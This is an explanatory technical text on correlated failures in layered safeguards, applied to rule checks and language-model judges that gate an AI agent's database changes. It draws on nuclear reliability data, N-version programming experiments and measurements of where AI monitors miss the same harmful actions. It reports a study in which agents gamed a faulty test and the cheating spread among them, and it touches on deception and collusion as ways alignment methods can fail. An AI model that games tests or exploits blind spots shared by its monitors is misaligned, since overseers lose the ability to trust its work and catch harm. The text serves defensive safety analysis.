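The cause matters most when one component has already failed and somebody has to decide whether the others are still safe to rely on. Suppose the owners discover that the judge has begun to approve everything. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to recalculate a tree in this position, and for the database they give very different answers:

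| What the owners know | Chance that the rule check misses | Lasting loss per harmful proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The cause affects only the judge | 0.1 | 0.0051 |
| The cause is unknown and may be shared | 0.18 | 0.0091 |
| The cause has disabled both monitors | 1 | 0.05 |

Bäckström and colleagues develop software for nuclear plants that stops treating a failure as a suspected common-cause failure once operators record that the remaining components have passed a test. The database's owners could similarly test the rule check right away by giving it harmful proposals that it should block.

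Between knowing nothing about the cause and knowing everything, analysts would like an estimate for each kind of cause. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, adapted the alpha factor for this purpose. The causal alpha factor uses the same ratio but counts only the failures from cause $i$:

$$\alpha_{k,i} = \frac{n_{k,i}}{n_{1,i} + n_{2,i} + \dots + n_{m,i}}$$

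The ordinary alpha equals the average of the causal factors, weighted by each cause's share of all failure events. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary alpha for a pair is 0.0107. The causal factors for design (0.0152), human error (0.0194) and the environment (0.0347) are all higher. The factors for the other two causes, faults inside the component and "other", are below 0.0107 and bring the average down.

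Some of the pressure for this model came from industry. The regulator uses these estimates to judge how serious a plant's lapse was, and companies objected that by using an ordinary alpha, it was holding them responsible for causes unrelated to the lapse.

Ma and colleagues also report separate priors for different types of component. This is how the priors for each subset compare with the general one:

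| Subset of failures | Prior compared with the general one |
|---|---|
| Faults inside the component, including wear | about 50% lower |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 40–80% higher |
| Environment | two to three times higher |
| Human error | up to 25% lower |
| Other or unknown cause | about 80% lower |
| Pumps and generators, all causes | 40–70% lower |
| Valves, all causes | 20–100% higher |
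| Strainers, all causes | two to three times higher |

The gaps can widen further when the laboratory adds data for particular equipment. Estimates for design causes then range from 90% below the ordinary alpha to 230% above it, and some for environmental causes are 16 times the ordinary alpha. Much less uncertainty than this would undermine the conclusion about the database. If the true beta could be anywhere from half to three times the assumed 0.1, the chance of a lasting loss is between 0.00076 and 0.0018, a range that includes the target.

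### How far to trust the causal figures

In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (2026), Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, of the electricity industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor maker Westinghouse, find the data too weak for such fine divisions. Their first objection is that the database allows only one cause per event. They cite a pump that failed after a steam leak made the room humid and maintenance staff had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. Whoever codes the event has to choose between the environment and human error, and the choice changes the estimates for both.

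The coding is also inconsistent. In one case, the record of the shared failure lists a construction error as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure. Only 2 common-cause events have an unknown cause, compared with about 438 independent ones. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this difference reflects the coding, for instance because analysts investigate a shared failure more thoroughly and so rarely leave its cause unknown.

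Extreme environmental stress has the opposite problem, with an alpha for pairs of 0.219, about ten times the average. But these failures follow from identifiable events, such as debris blocking a plant's cooling water, so Wishart and colleagues would model those events directly and leave the failures out of the alpha factors. They also question 53 of the 164 events between 2006 and 2020, about a third, in which an instrument's setting had drifted out of tolerance, since this may not have stopped anything from working. (The match with the 1997–2001 count is a coincidence.)

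About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that the plausible upper limit is more than 20 times the middle estimate. Wishart and colleagues regard such estimates as undetermined. For 5% of the causal estimates, the error factor is above 10,000.

There is little dispute about which estimates to use in practice. Ma and colleagues also prefer estimates by component type to estimates by cause, and they report that no further research on causal factors is planned. Bäckström and colleagues likewise find the cause coding insufficient. Causal factors are still worth asking about after a failure, even where the table of numbers isn't useful.

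### Estimating without a record

Most designers have no failure database at all. IEC 61508 offers them a scoring checklist. Engineers earn points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies, staggered maintenance and protection against heat and vibration. The score then gives a beta factor:

| Score | Beta for processors and other logic | Beta for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
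| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 119 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 69 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

The checklist makes engineers look at each shared condition and gives them a reason to improve it. But the points come from engineering judgement, so the result is a consistent opinion rather than a measurement. The standard also limits the method to hardware-related failures. Even the worst score gives logic a beta of 5%, which is far too low for the design faults that copies of a program share.

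The other source is expert judgement, which Wishart and colleagues recommend for cases the nuclear data don't cover. People find it hard to estimate a beta factor directly, so it is better to ask them about concrete cases. The database's owners could ask several engineers, separately, how many of the next 100 harmful proposals that the rule check misses will also get past the judge. An answer of 10 means the two fail independently, and 18 corresponds to a beta of 0.1. If the answers ranged from 12 to 40, the chance of a lasting loss would range from 0.00066 to 0.0021. Whether the design met its target would then depend on which engineer was right, so the owners would have to measure directly how often the rule check and the judge miss the same proposal.

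### Diverse layers and software

A beta factor designed for identical hardware transfers poorly to layers that differ, partly because it is unclear which layer's miss rate to multiply it by. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful proposals and a narrower, better check misses 1%. With a beta of 0.1, the estimated share of harmful proposals that both layers miss is 1% using the judge's miss rate and 0.1% using the other check's. The first estimate would mean that the judge also misses every harmful proposal that the better check misses.

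Bäckström and colleagues avoid this by entering the probability of the shared failure directly. If the owners believe that 0.002 of harmful proposals defeat both checks for a common reason, they subtract that from each check's own rate, and the joint miss rate is

$$0.002 + 0.098 \times 0.008 = 0.0028$$

The arithmetic now works for unequal layers, but the owners still have to find the 0.002 somewhere.

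The nuclear record is little help, because the laboratory collects its data mainly on similar components within one system. When a plant's backup generator is different enough to need its own failure data, the NRC recommends leaving it out of the group. It acknowledges that this understates the risk, since the generators may share maintenance practices and an environment. In 1998, for example, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at one plant, which had two kinds of pump so that they wouldn't fail together. The NRC still advises against modelling such cases separately, because there are so few of them that the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit. It recommends treating the possible underestimate as an uncertainty instead.

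That convention is reasonable for a plant with decades of operating experience. For the database, it would put two differently built monitors in separate groups and set their beta to zero, the most favourable row of the earlier table, without evidence that they fail independently.

Diverse layers can also have a lower joint miss rate than the beta-factor model allows. If the rule check misses only subtle changes and the judge misses only very long commands, few proposals will get past both, and the joint miss rate could be below 0.01. No beta factor between 0 and 1 gives a result that low for these monitors.

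Software adds a problem because its failures depend more on inputs than on wear or time. An update can change which inputs cause failures, so last year's failure record may be of little use for estimating this year's rate. The beta factor also treats all misses outside the shared part as independent, so it leaves out the effect of hard demands that Littlewood and Rushby described.

For digital control systems, Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that are often both called common-cause failure. An internal common-cause failure disables redundant parts of the digital system itself, such as two copies of software that do the same job. An external one is a single failure in the digital system that disables several pieces of equipment that rely on that system, perhaps in different systems.

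In the database example, if two copies of the gate crash on the same input, that is an internal failure. If one gate crashes and stops both new orders and the restoration of old data, that is an external failure. An external failure doesn't need a beta factor, because the connection is known. Ma and colleagues recommend modelling it explicitly, so the gate's crash would appear as the same basic event everywhere it has an effect, as the bypass did in both halves of the earlier tree. The analyst must then exclude the crash from the beta factor, or the tree will count it twice.

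A parameter is still necessary for internal failures, but it has no established value. In fiscal year 2024, the US regulator asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether the nuclear industry's operating experience could provide one. The study was still under way in July 2026.

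## Measuring whether software and AI layers fail together

Where no failure record exists, engineers can measure dependence directly by running separately built programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. The classic experiment of this kind is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). It tested a method in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

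### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 were run on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

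Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. Their individual failure counts imply that, if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. One of them was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of the code differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Programs from different universities often failed on the same cases. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

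Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that voting is useless.

### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how much more often separately written programs fail together because of the hard demands that Littlewood and Rushby describe. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If we pick two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

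$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if the layers fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the probability is higher in practice.

Suppose the owners of the database use two similar language-model judges. Of 1,000 harmful proposals, 900 are ordinary, and each judge misses 5% of them. The other 100 are hard, and each judge misses 55% of those. Each judge therefore misses 45 ordinary proposals and 55 hard ones, which gives the same miss rate of 0.1 as before. Both judges miss

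$$0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 0.0325$$

or more than three times the 0.01 that independence predicts. A beta factor of about 0.27 would give the same result.

A majority vote among three such judges would miss about 57% of the hard proposals, slightly more than a single judge, because voting makes the result worse on cases where most versions fail.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, which may find different cases hard. The variance then becomes the covariance in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, which can be negative. As Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out, this means that deliberately different methods can in principle do better than independence. Here is an example with the rule check and one judge:

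| Harmful proposals | Rule check misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary ones | 5% | 5% | 2 |
| 100 with disguised commands | 55% | 5% | 2.75 |
| 100 that are harmful only in context | 5% | 55% | 2.75 |
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 7.5 |

Each monitor is as good as in the previous example, but together they miss 7.5 proposals in 1,000 instead of 32.5. Littlewood and Miller also worked out the best way to distribute different methods among the versions for certain systems that need only one working version. They found no simple rule that designers could apply to two-out-of-three voting.

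### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, many versions of a program are easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They ran 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

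The agents' programs did well individually, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. This excess looks much smaller than the one in 1986, but it isn't good evidence that agents are more independent than students, because one very poor program raised the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, and pairs that include it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 coincidences, when fewer than 3 would be expected if failures were independent.

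Using a different language or agent often made no difference to which inputs a program failed on. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared mostly in two of the specification's 15 launch conditions, which depend on whether three nonconsecutive data points fit inside a circle of a given size.

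Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for two conditions about angles, where the wording is ambiguous, but the circle error looks like an ordinary mistake in geometry. Acceptance testing was unlikely to catch it, because a program that fails on 419 cases in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote:

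| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million cases | 387 | 131 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |

Redundancy clearly helped, even though the programs did not fail independently, but most of the improvement in the average came from outvoting the one very poor program. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, not far above the groups' average of 131. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, so voting hardly reduced the shared error when two members of a group had it.

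The results don't justify multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs to claim a very low joint rate. They do support the view that redundancy can be worth its cost, especially when another version costs little. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, took much the same view of the earlier evidence, which clearly showed some gain in reliability but left its size in dispute.

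Redundancy is easier to justify for the database's monitors than for voting programs because either monitor can block a proposal. No matter how closely their failures are linked, the pair can't miss more harm than the better monitor would alone.

### Rule checks and language-model judges

A program that calculates launch conditions is very different from a monitor that judges an agent's actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five such monitors, or layers, on 1,119 labelled agent actions. The correct verdict was to block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. The first layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language-model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus).

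The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, both would miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29, or 5.2%. The rule layer missed slightly more on its own, 13.4%, but only 7 actions, or 1.3%, were missed by both it and Opus. This is close to the 1.4% expected if those two layers failed independently.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

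$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

$P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The formula gives the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would have the same joint miss rate. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so $g$ is simply that rate:

$$n = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} = 1.32$$

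The second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. Two independent layers would score 2, and two that compensate for each other's weaknesses would score higher. The minimum score is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates and higher if they differ, so a score needs to be compared with the minimum for those layers.

The judges could also refer an action to a person, and Yang scored these referrals both as caught and as missed:

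| Layers | Joint misses, referrals caught | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, referrals missed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

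The rules and one judge do better than four judges if referrals to a person count as misses, but four judges do slightly better than the rules and Opus if referrals count as caught. The difference mostly comes from GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% when referrals count as caught and 9.8% when they count as misses. The choice of method reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right method for a particular system depends on who receives the referrals. If that person wrongly approves one harmful action in five, a fifth of the harmful referrals should count as misses.

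Using a judge from a different company helped little. Yang also tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions. When referrals were scored as misses, DeepSeek and any other judge were together worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, while DeepSeek and the rules were worth 1.83. A second supplier may still protect against an outage, or against an attack that works on only one family of models, but these results give little reason to count its judge as a separate layer.

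It isn't clear why the judges fail together. The same actions may be hard for all of them to judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or they may share something from training. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, and concludes that the data can't settle the question.

A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how many of the other layers' misses it would catch. Yang took each possible group of three judges and counted how many of the group's misses another layer would catch, scoring referrals as misses. The rule layer caught 17 to 28, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extra set of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no harmful action that a group of judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone,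 still caught two or three of each group's misses.

### How far the gate results carry over

If each of the database's two monitors misses 10% of harmful proposals, their joint miss rate is $0.1^n$. Yang's results then make a large difference to the design:

| Monitors | Both miss | Lasting loss per harmful proposal | Years between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, 1.32 equivalent layers | 0.048 | 0.0024 | 4 |
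| Rule check and judge, 1.86 equivalent layers | 0.014 | 0.00075 | 13 |

The second row uses the lowest value for a rule–judge pair when referrals count as misses, and still meets the target of one loss in ten years. Two judges would fall far short of the target.

This is encouraging for the example's design, but the rules have to suit the work. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in the two sets its developers had used to tune or patch it, but 52.9% in the third set, which covered cloud services and other unfamiliar work. If the database's rule check missed that many, the two monitors would together miss about 5% even if their failures were fully independent, which is no better than the two judges in the table.

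Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but a formal test couldn't establish that they were independent. The evidence for independence was also weaker on a set of risky shell commands from another research team. Every layer missed most of the commands, and the rule–judge pairs scored about midway between full dependence and independence.

The study included no attacks adapted to the layers, so its joint miss rates are weak evidence of how well the layers would stop an attacker who keeps rewording an action to get it past every layer.

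### Alignment methods that may fail in the same conditions

The agent and the judge are both products of training, so a weakness in the training method could affect both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered this possibility for seven alignment methods, which are ways to train or design AI systems so that they don't cause harm. They asked whether each method might fail in any of these conditions:

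- Cost: developers won't accept the expense or loss of performance that the method involves.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- Spillover: training on a narrow bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
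- Judging: it isn't much easier to evaluate an answer than to produce one.
- Generalization: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | Capability, deception, spillover, judging, generalization |
| AI feedback | Uses an AI's ratings, based on written principles | The same five, and collusion |
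| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, judging, generalization; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes a concept inside the model | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
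| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalization |

The first three methods fit easily into current training, and they share five conditions. A developer who used all three and counted them as independent protections would probably overstate the safety they provide. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, whose weaknesses overlap much less, but they add that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

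Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They did not run the methods on common cases or count joint failures. An entry in their table means a non-negligible chance of failure in that condition. It doesn't indicate how likely the condition is, or how often two methods would both fail in it. For example, if a condition had a 1% chance of arising, and two methods each independently failed in it half the time, the condition would add only 0.25 percentage points to the chance of both failing. Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai's discussion says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although their table rates it as prone to neither.

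The comparison is most useful as a list of possible shared causes of failure to test. The database's owners could check whether the judge still catches harmful proposals when the agent gives false but persuasive reasons for them, or when the proposals are too complex for the judge to evaluate.

### Dependence that develops in service

Yang's judges and the programmers in both voting experiments worked separately. Deployed agents often read each other's messages and results, so their failures can become linked after testing ends. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

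Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

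Three agents that each cheat independently 7% of the time would all cheat on about one task in 3,000. If each agent's rate rose to 94%, they would all cheat on about 83% of tasks. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this change.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them then cheated. A monitor can therefore reject almost every harmful proposal while the number of such proposals keeps rising. If harmful proposals rose from 100 to 1,000 a year in the database example, the expected time between lasting losses would fall from 18 years to less than two, even if every layer worked as well as before.

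Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could read the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

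The results vary a great deal between models, and about four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

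These experiments tested agents doing the work, not monitors. It would still be sensible for each monitor to give its verdict before seeing the other's, because a judge that copies the rule check catches nothing the rule check misses. The database's owners should also keep rejected proposals out of the agents' shared record. They would have to test whether this works, because Vaid only suggests removing rejected cheats as future research.

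### How to measure joint misses

The database's owners can measure their own monitors like this:

1. Collect harmful and harmless proposals that resemble the agent's real work, and have two people label them separately.
2. Remove any notes that give away the answer. On Yang's unfamiliar set, the DeepSeek judge missed several harmful actions when it read only the action, but none when it also read a person's description.
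3. Decide in advance how to score referrals and missing answers.
4. Run every layer on every case, and record which version of each model answered. In Yang's study, an older model than the one requested answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus, usually without any warning.
5. Count the harmful cases that each layer misses, those that each pair misses, and those that all the layers miss. Count the false alarms as well.
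6. Calculate an interval for the joint miss rate, and compare its upper end with the target.
7. Test possible new layers on the cases that the existing layers all miss.
8. Confirm the choice on fresh cases, and measure again when a model, a prompt or the rules change.

The cases in step 1 should include the agent's own harmful proposals as well as invented ones. Ghanem proposes dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. If the judge misses 30% of the agent's harmful proposals but only 10% of the invented ones, the ratio is 3, and a test using only invented cases would understate the judge's miss rate on the agent's proposals by a factor of three.

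Step 6 determines how many cases the owners need. With the auditor and the other parts as they are, the design meets its target if both monitors miss no more than about 1.9% of harmful proposals. These three results all look good at first:

| Harmful cases | Both monitors miss | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 2.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

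The first result has no joint misses, but only the last shows that the monitors are good enough. This kind of testing can't verify much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

In step 7, suppose 10 of the 1,000 harmful cases still get past both monitors, and the owners are considering two additions. One is a second judge, which misses only 5% of all harmful cases but catches just 2 of those 10. The other is a trial run on a copy of the database, which misses 60% of all harmful cases because many kinds of harm don't show up in a short trial, but catches 7 of the 10. The owners should choose the trial run, as long as it doesn't block too many harmless changes. They also need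 to confirm the choice on fresh cases, because with only 10 cases, one candidate can easily look better by luck.

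## Testing the system and finding hidden faults in service

Engineers measure miss rates before launch on working monitors, but a monitor can later stop working without anyone knowing. Suppose an update leaves the database's rule check with an empty list of rules, so that it approves everything. The agent makes a harmful proposal only about once every four days, and the judge still blocks nine in ten of them. Harmless changes go through as usual, perhaps with fewer complaints about false alarms. The fault can stay hidden for months, and for longer if the other layers are better.

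### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a safeguard fails silently at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, and engineers test it every $T$ days. Assume that the test always reveals the fault and that repair is immediate. The chance that the safeguard is broken $t$ days after a test is approximately $\lambda t$. As Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, show, this produces a saw-tooth curve that climbs from zero and drops back at each test. Its average height is the average unavailability:

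$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

In other words, a failure is equally likely on any day between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. For one silent failure per 1,000 days, the results are:

| Test interval | Average unavailability | Chance that the safeguard is broken just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.0035 | 0.007 |
| 30 days | 0.015 | 0.03 |
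| 365 days | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The last row uses the exact exponential formula, because the straight-line approximation is too high when $\lambda T$ is large.

Hidden faults matter most in the most reliable safeguards. With monthly tests, they raise the rule check's miss rate only from 0.1 to about 0.114. If the gate developed hidden faults at the same rate, and each made it release everything until the next test, its chance of wrongly releasing a proposal would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.015. The chance of a lasting loss per harmful proposal would then rise from 0.00056 to 0.0013, which exceeds the target of 0.001. Weekly tests would reduce that chance to 0.00073. The auditor can find such faults even sooner by comparing every release with the monitors' verdicts.

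A test that misses some faults is worth much less than the formula suggests. If a monthly test reveals four-fifths of silent failures and only a thorough yearly test reveals the rest, the average unavailability is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 \times \frac{30}{2} + 0.2 \times 0.001 \times \frac{365}{2} = 0.0485$$

or more than three times the 0.015 for a perfect monthly test. Three-quarters of this comes from the faults that the monthly test misses, so improving that test would help more than running it weekly.

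Testing too often can also do harm if each test takes the safeguard out of action. If a test takes an hour, total unavailability is lowest with a test about every nine days, and daily tests would be worse than monthly ones. The database's proposed tests avoid this problem because they keep the safeguards in action.

### Why tests should not all happen at once

Take two safeguards with this failure rate, each tested every 30 days. Each is unavailable 0.015 of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 0.000225. But if engineers test both at the same moment, both are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. The correct figure is the average of the product:

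$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2 \, dt = \frac{\lambda^2 T^2}{3} = 0.0003$$

This is a third higher than the product of the averages, even though the two safeguards fail independently. Testing the second one 15 days after the first changes the result to

$$\frac{5}{24}\lambda^2 T^2 \approx 0.00019$$

because one safeguard has always had a test within the last 15 days.

Staggered tests help more against shared causes than against independent faults. Suppose something also disables both safeguards together once in 10,000 days. With simultaneous tests, this fault stays hidden for 15 days on average and adds 0.0015 to the joint unavailability. With staggered tests, whichever test comes first can reveal it, so the average falls to 7.5 days and the addition to 0.00075. This reduction is several times larger than the one for independent faults, but it requires engineers to test all of a component's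 partners when that component fails its test, a rule Krcal and Bäckström include in their description of staggered testing.

Krcal and Bäckström warn against counting the benefit of staggered testing twice, which happens when analysts use failure probabilities from equipment whose tests were already staggered and then reduce them again. Their calculation also assumes that a successful test of one component rules out any failure it shares with the others. This is reasonable for a dead power supply, but not for two language models that misjudge the same unusual command. That weakness is present from the first day and an ordinary test won't trigger it, so no schedule of routine tests reduces it.

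### Breaking parts on purpose

Routine tests check whether each part works. Fault injection checks whether the rest of the system copes when a part doesn't. Engineers deliberately disable a component, delay it, corrupt its data or make it contradict another component. For the database, the faults could include these:

| Part | Disable | Delay | Corrupt | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Stop the program | Hold its verdict past the time limit | Load an empty list of rules | Make it approve what the judge blocks |
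| Judge | Cut its connection | Hold its verdict past the time limit | Send it the wrong proposal | Make it approve what the rule check blocks |
| Gate | Crash it halfway through a change | Hold a change until its approval expires | Damage its list of used approvals | Make its standby copy decide differently |
| Database's log | Stop recording | Deliver entries three days late | Remove some entries | Make it disagree with the gate's record |
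| Auditor | Stop the program | Hold its report for three days | Give it the gate's log instead | Make it report no harm when the hosting company's record shows a deletion |

The delays of three days matter because the hosting company keeps deleted data for only 48 hours.

The procedure could run like this:

1. Write down what should happen after each fault, who or what should notice it, and how soon.
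2. Set up a copy of the whole system, and replace the agent with a script that sends a fixed mixture of harmless and harmful proposals.
3. Introduce one fault.
4. Record whether a harmful change got through, whether the system reached its safe state, how long that took, and who noticed first.
5. Remove the fault, and confirm that a harmless test change succeeds and a forbidden one fails.
6. Repeat with pairs of faults.
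7. Correct the fault tree wherever the result differs from the prediction.

A fault that only the engineer who introduced it has noticed counts as latent, even if no harm followed.

Step 6 requires choosing which pairs of faults to test first, because the five parts form ten pairs and, with four faults per part, 160 combinations. The cut sets reduce the first round to five pairs: the two monitors, each monitor with the auditor, the gate with the auditor, and a bypass with the auditor. The last two pairs are complete cut sets, so they should cause a lasting loss, and the test measures how long it takes someone to notice. If a single fault causes a lasting loss, the fault tree is incomplete.

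Harder and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fault on their racing car: code that stops running, sensors that give bad data or none, and code that runs but produces an unsafe output. A heartbeat reveals only the first kind, which is the easiest to detect. The empty list of rules is a fault of the third kind, because the rule check still responds promptly and in the right format.

Fault injection can also reveal unknown dependencies. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The software didn't need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid a GPS dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

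### How much a run of successful tests can show

Fault injection shows how a system responds to the faults that engineers chose. To support a number, they need many demands like those the system will meet in service. If a safeguard fails on one demand in 1,000, its chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $0.999^n$. This falls below 1% when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603$$

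A run of 4,603 demands without a failure supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001. For other targets, the number of failure-free demands needed is about 4.6 divided by the target for 99% confidence, or 3 divided by the target for 95% confidence.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, considered whether software that fails a test and is repaired should face the same test again. The question arose over a reactor's protection system, whose software was to be tested on 5,000 simulated demands, then repaired and retested after any failure. If the test stays the same, a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so with enough attempts it will eventually pass.

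Their first rule therefore takes earlier failures into account. If the software fails on the first demand, it must then complete 6,634 demands without a failure. If it fails on the 1,000th, it needs another 5,635, and if it fails when the test is almost finished, it needs only 2,033. This assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault, which is hard to defend for a language model because a new prompt or further training can change its answers to any question. It would be safer to ignore the earlier successes but still count the failure, and require 6,634 further demands without a failure however late the first one came.

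The owners can't treat the failure probability as 0.001 just because the safeguard passed the test. Littlewood and Wright point out that there is still a 1% chance that the probability is higher, in which case it could be anywhere up to 1. If the assessor initially considered every failure probability equally likely, a safeguard that has just passed 4,602 demands has only an even chance of getting through the next 4,603 without a failure.

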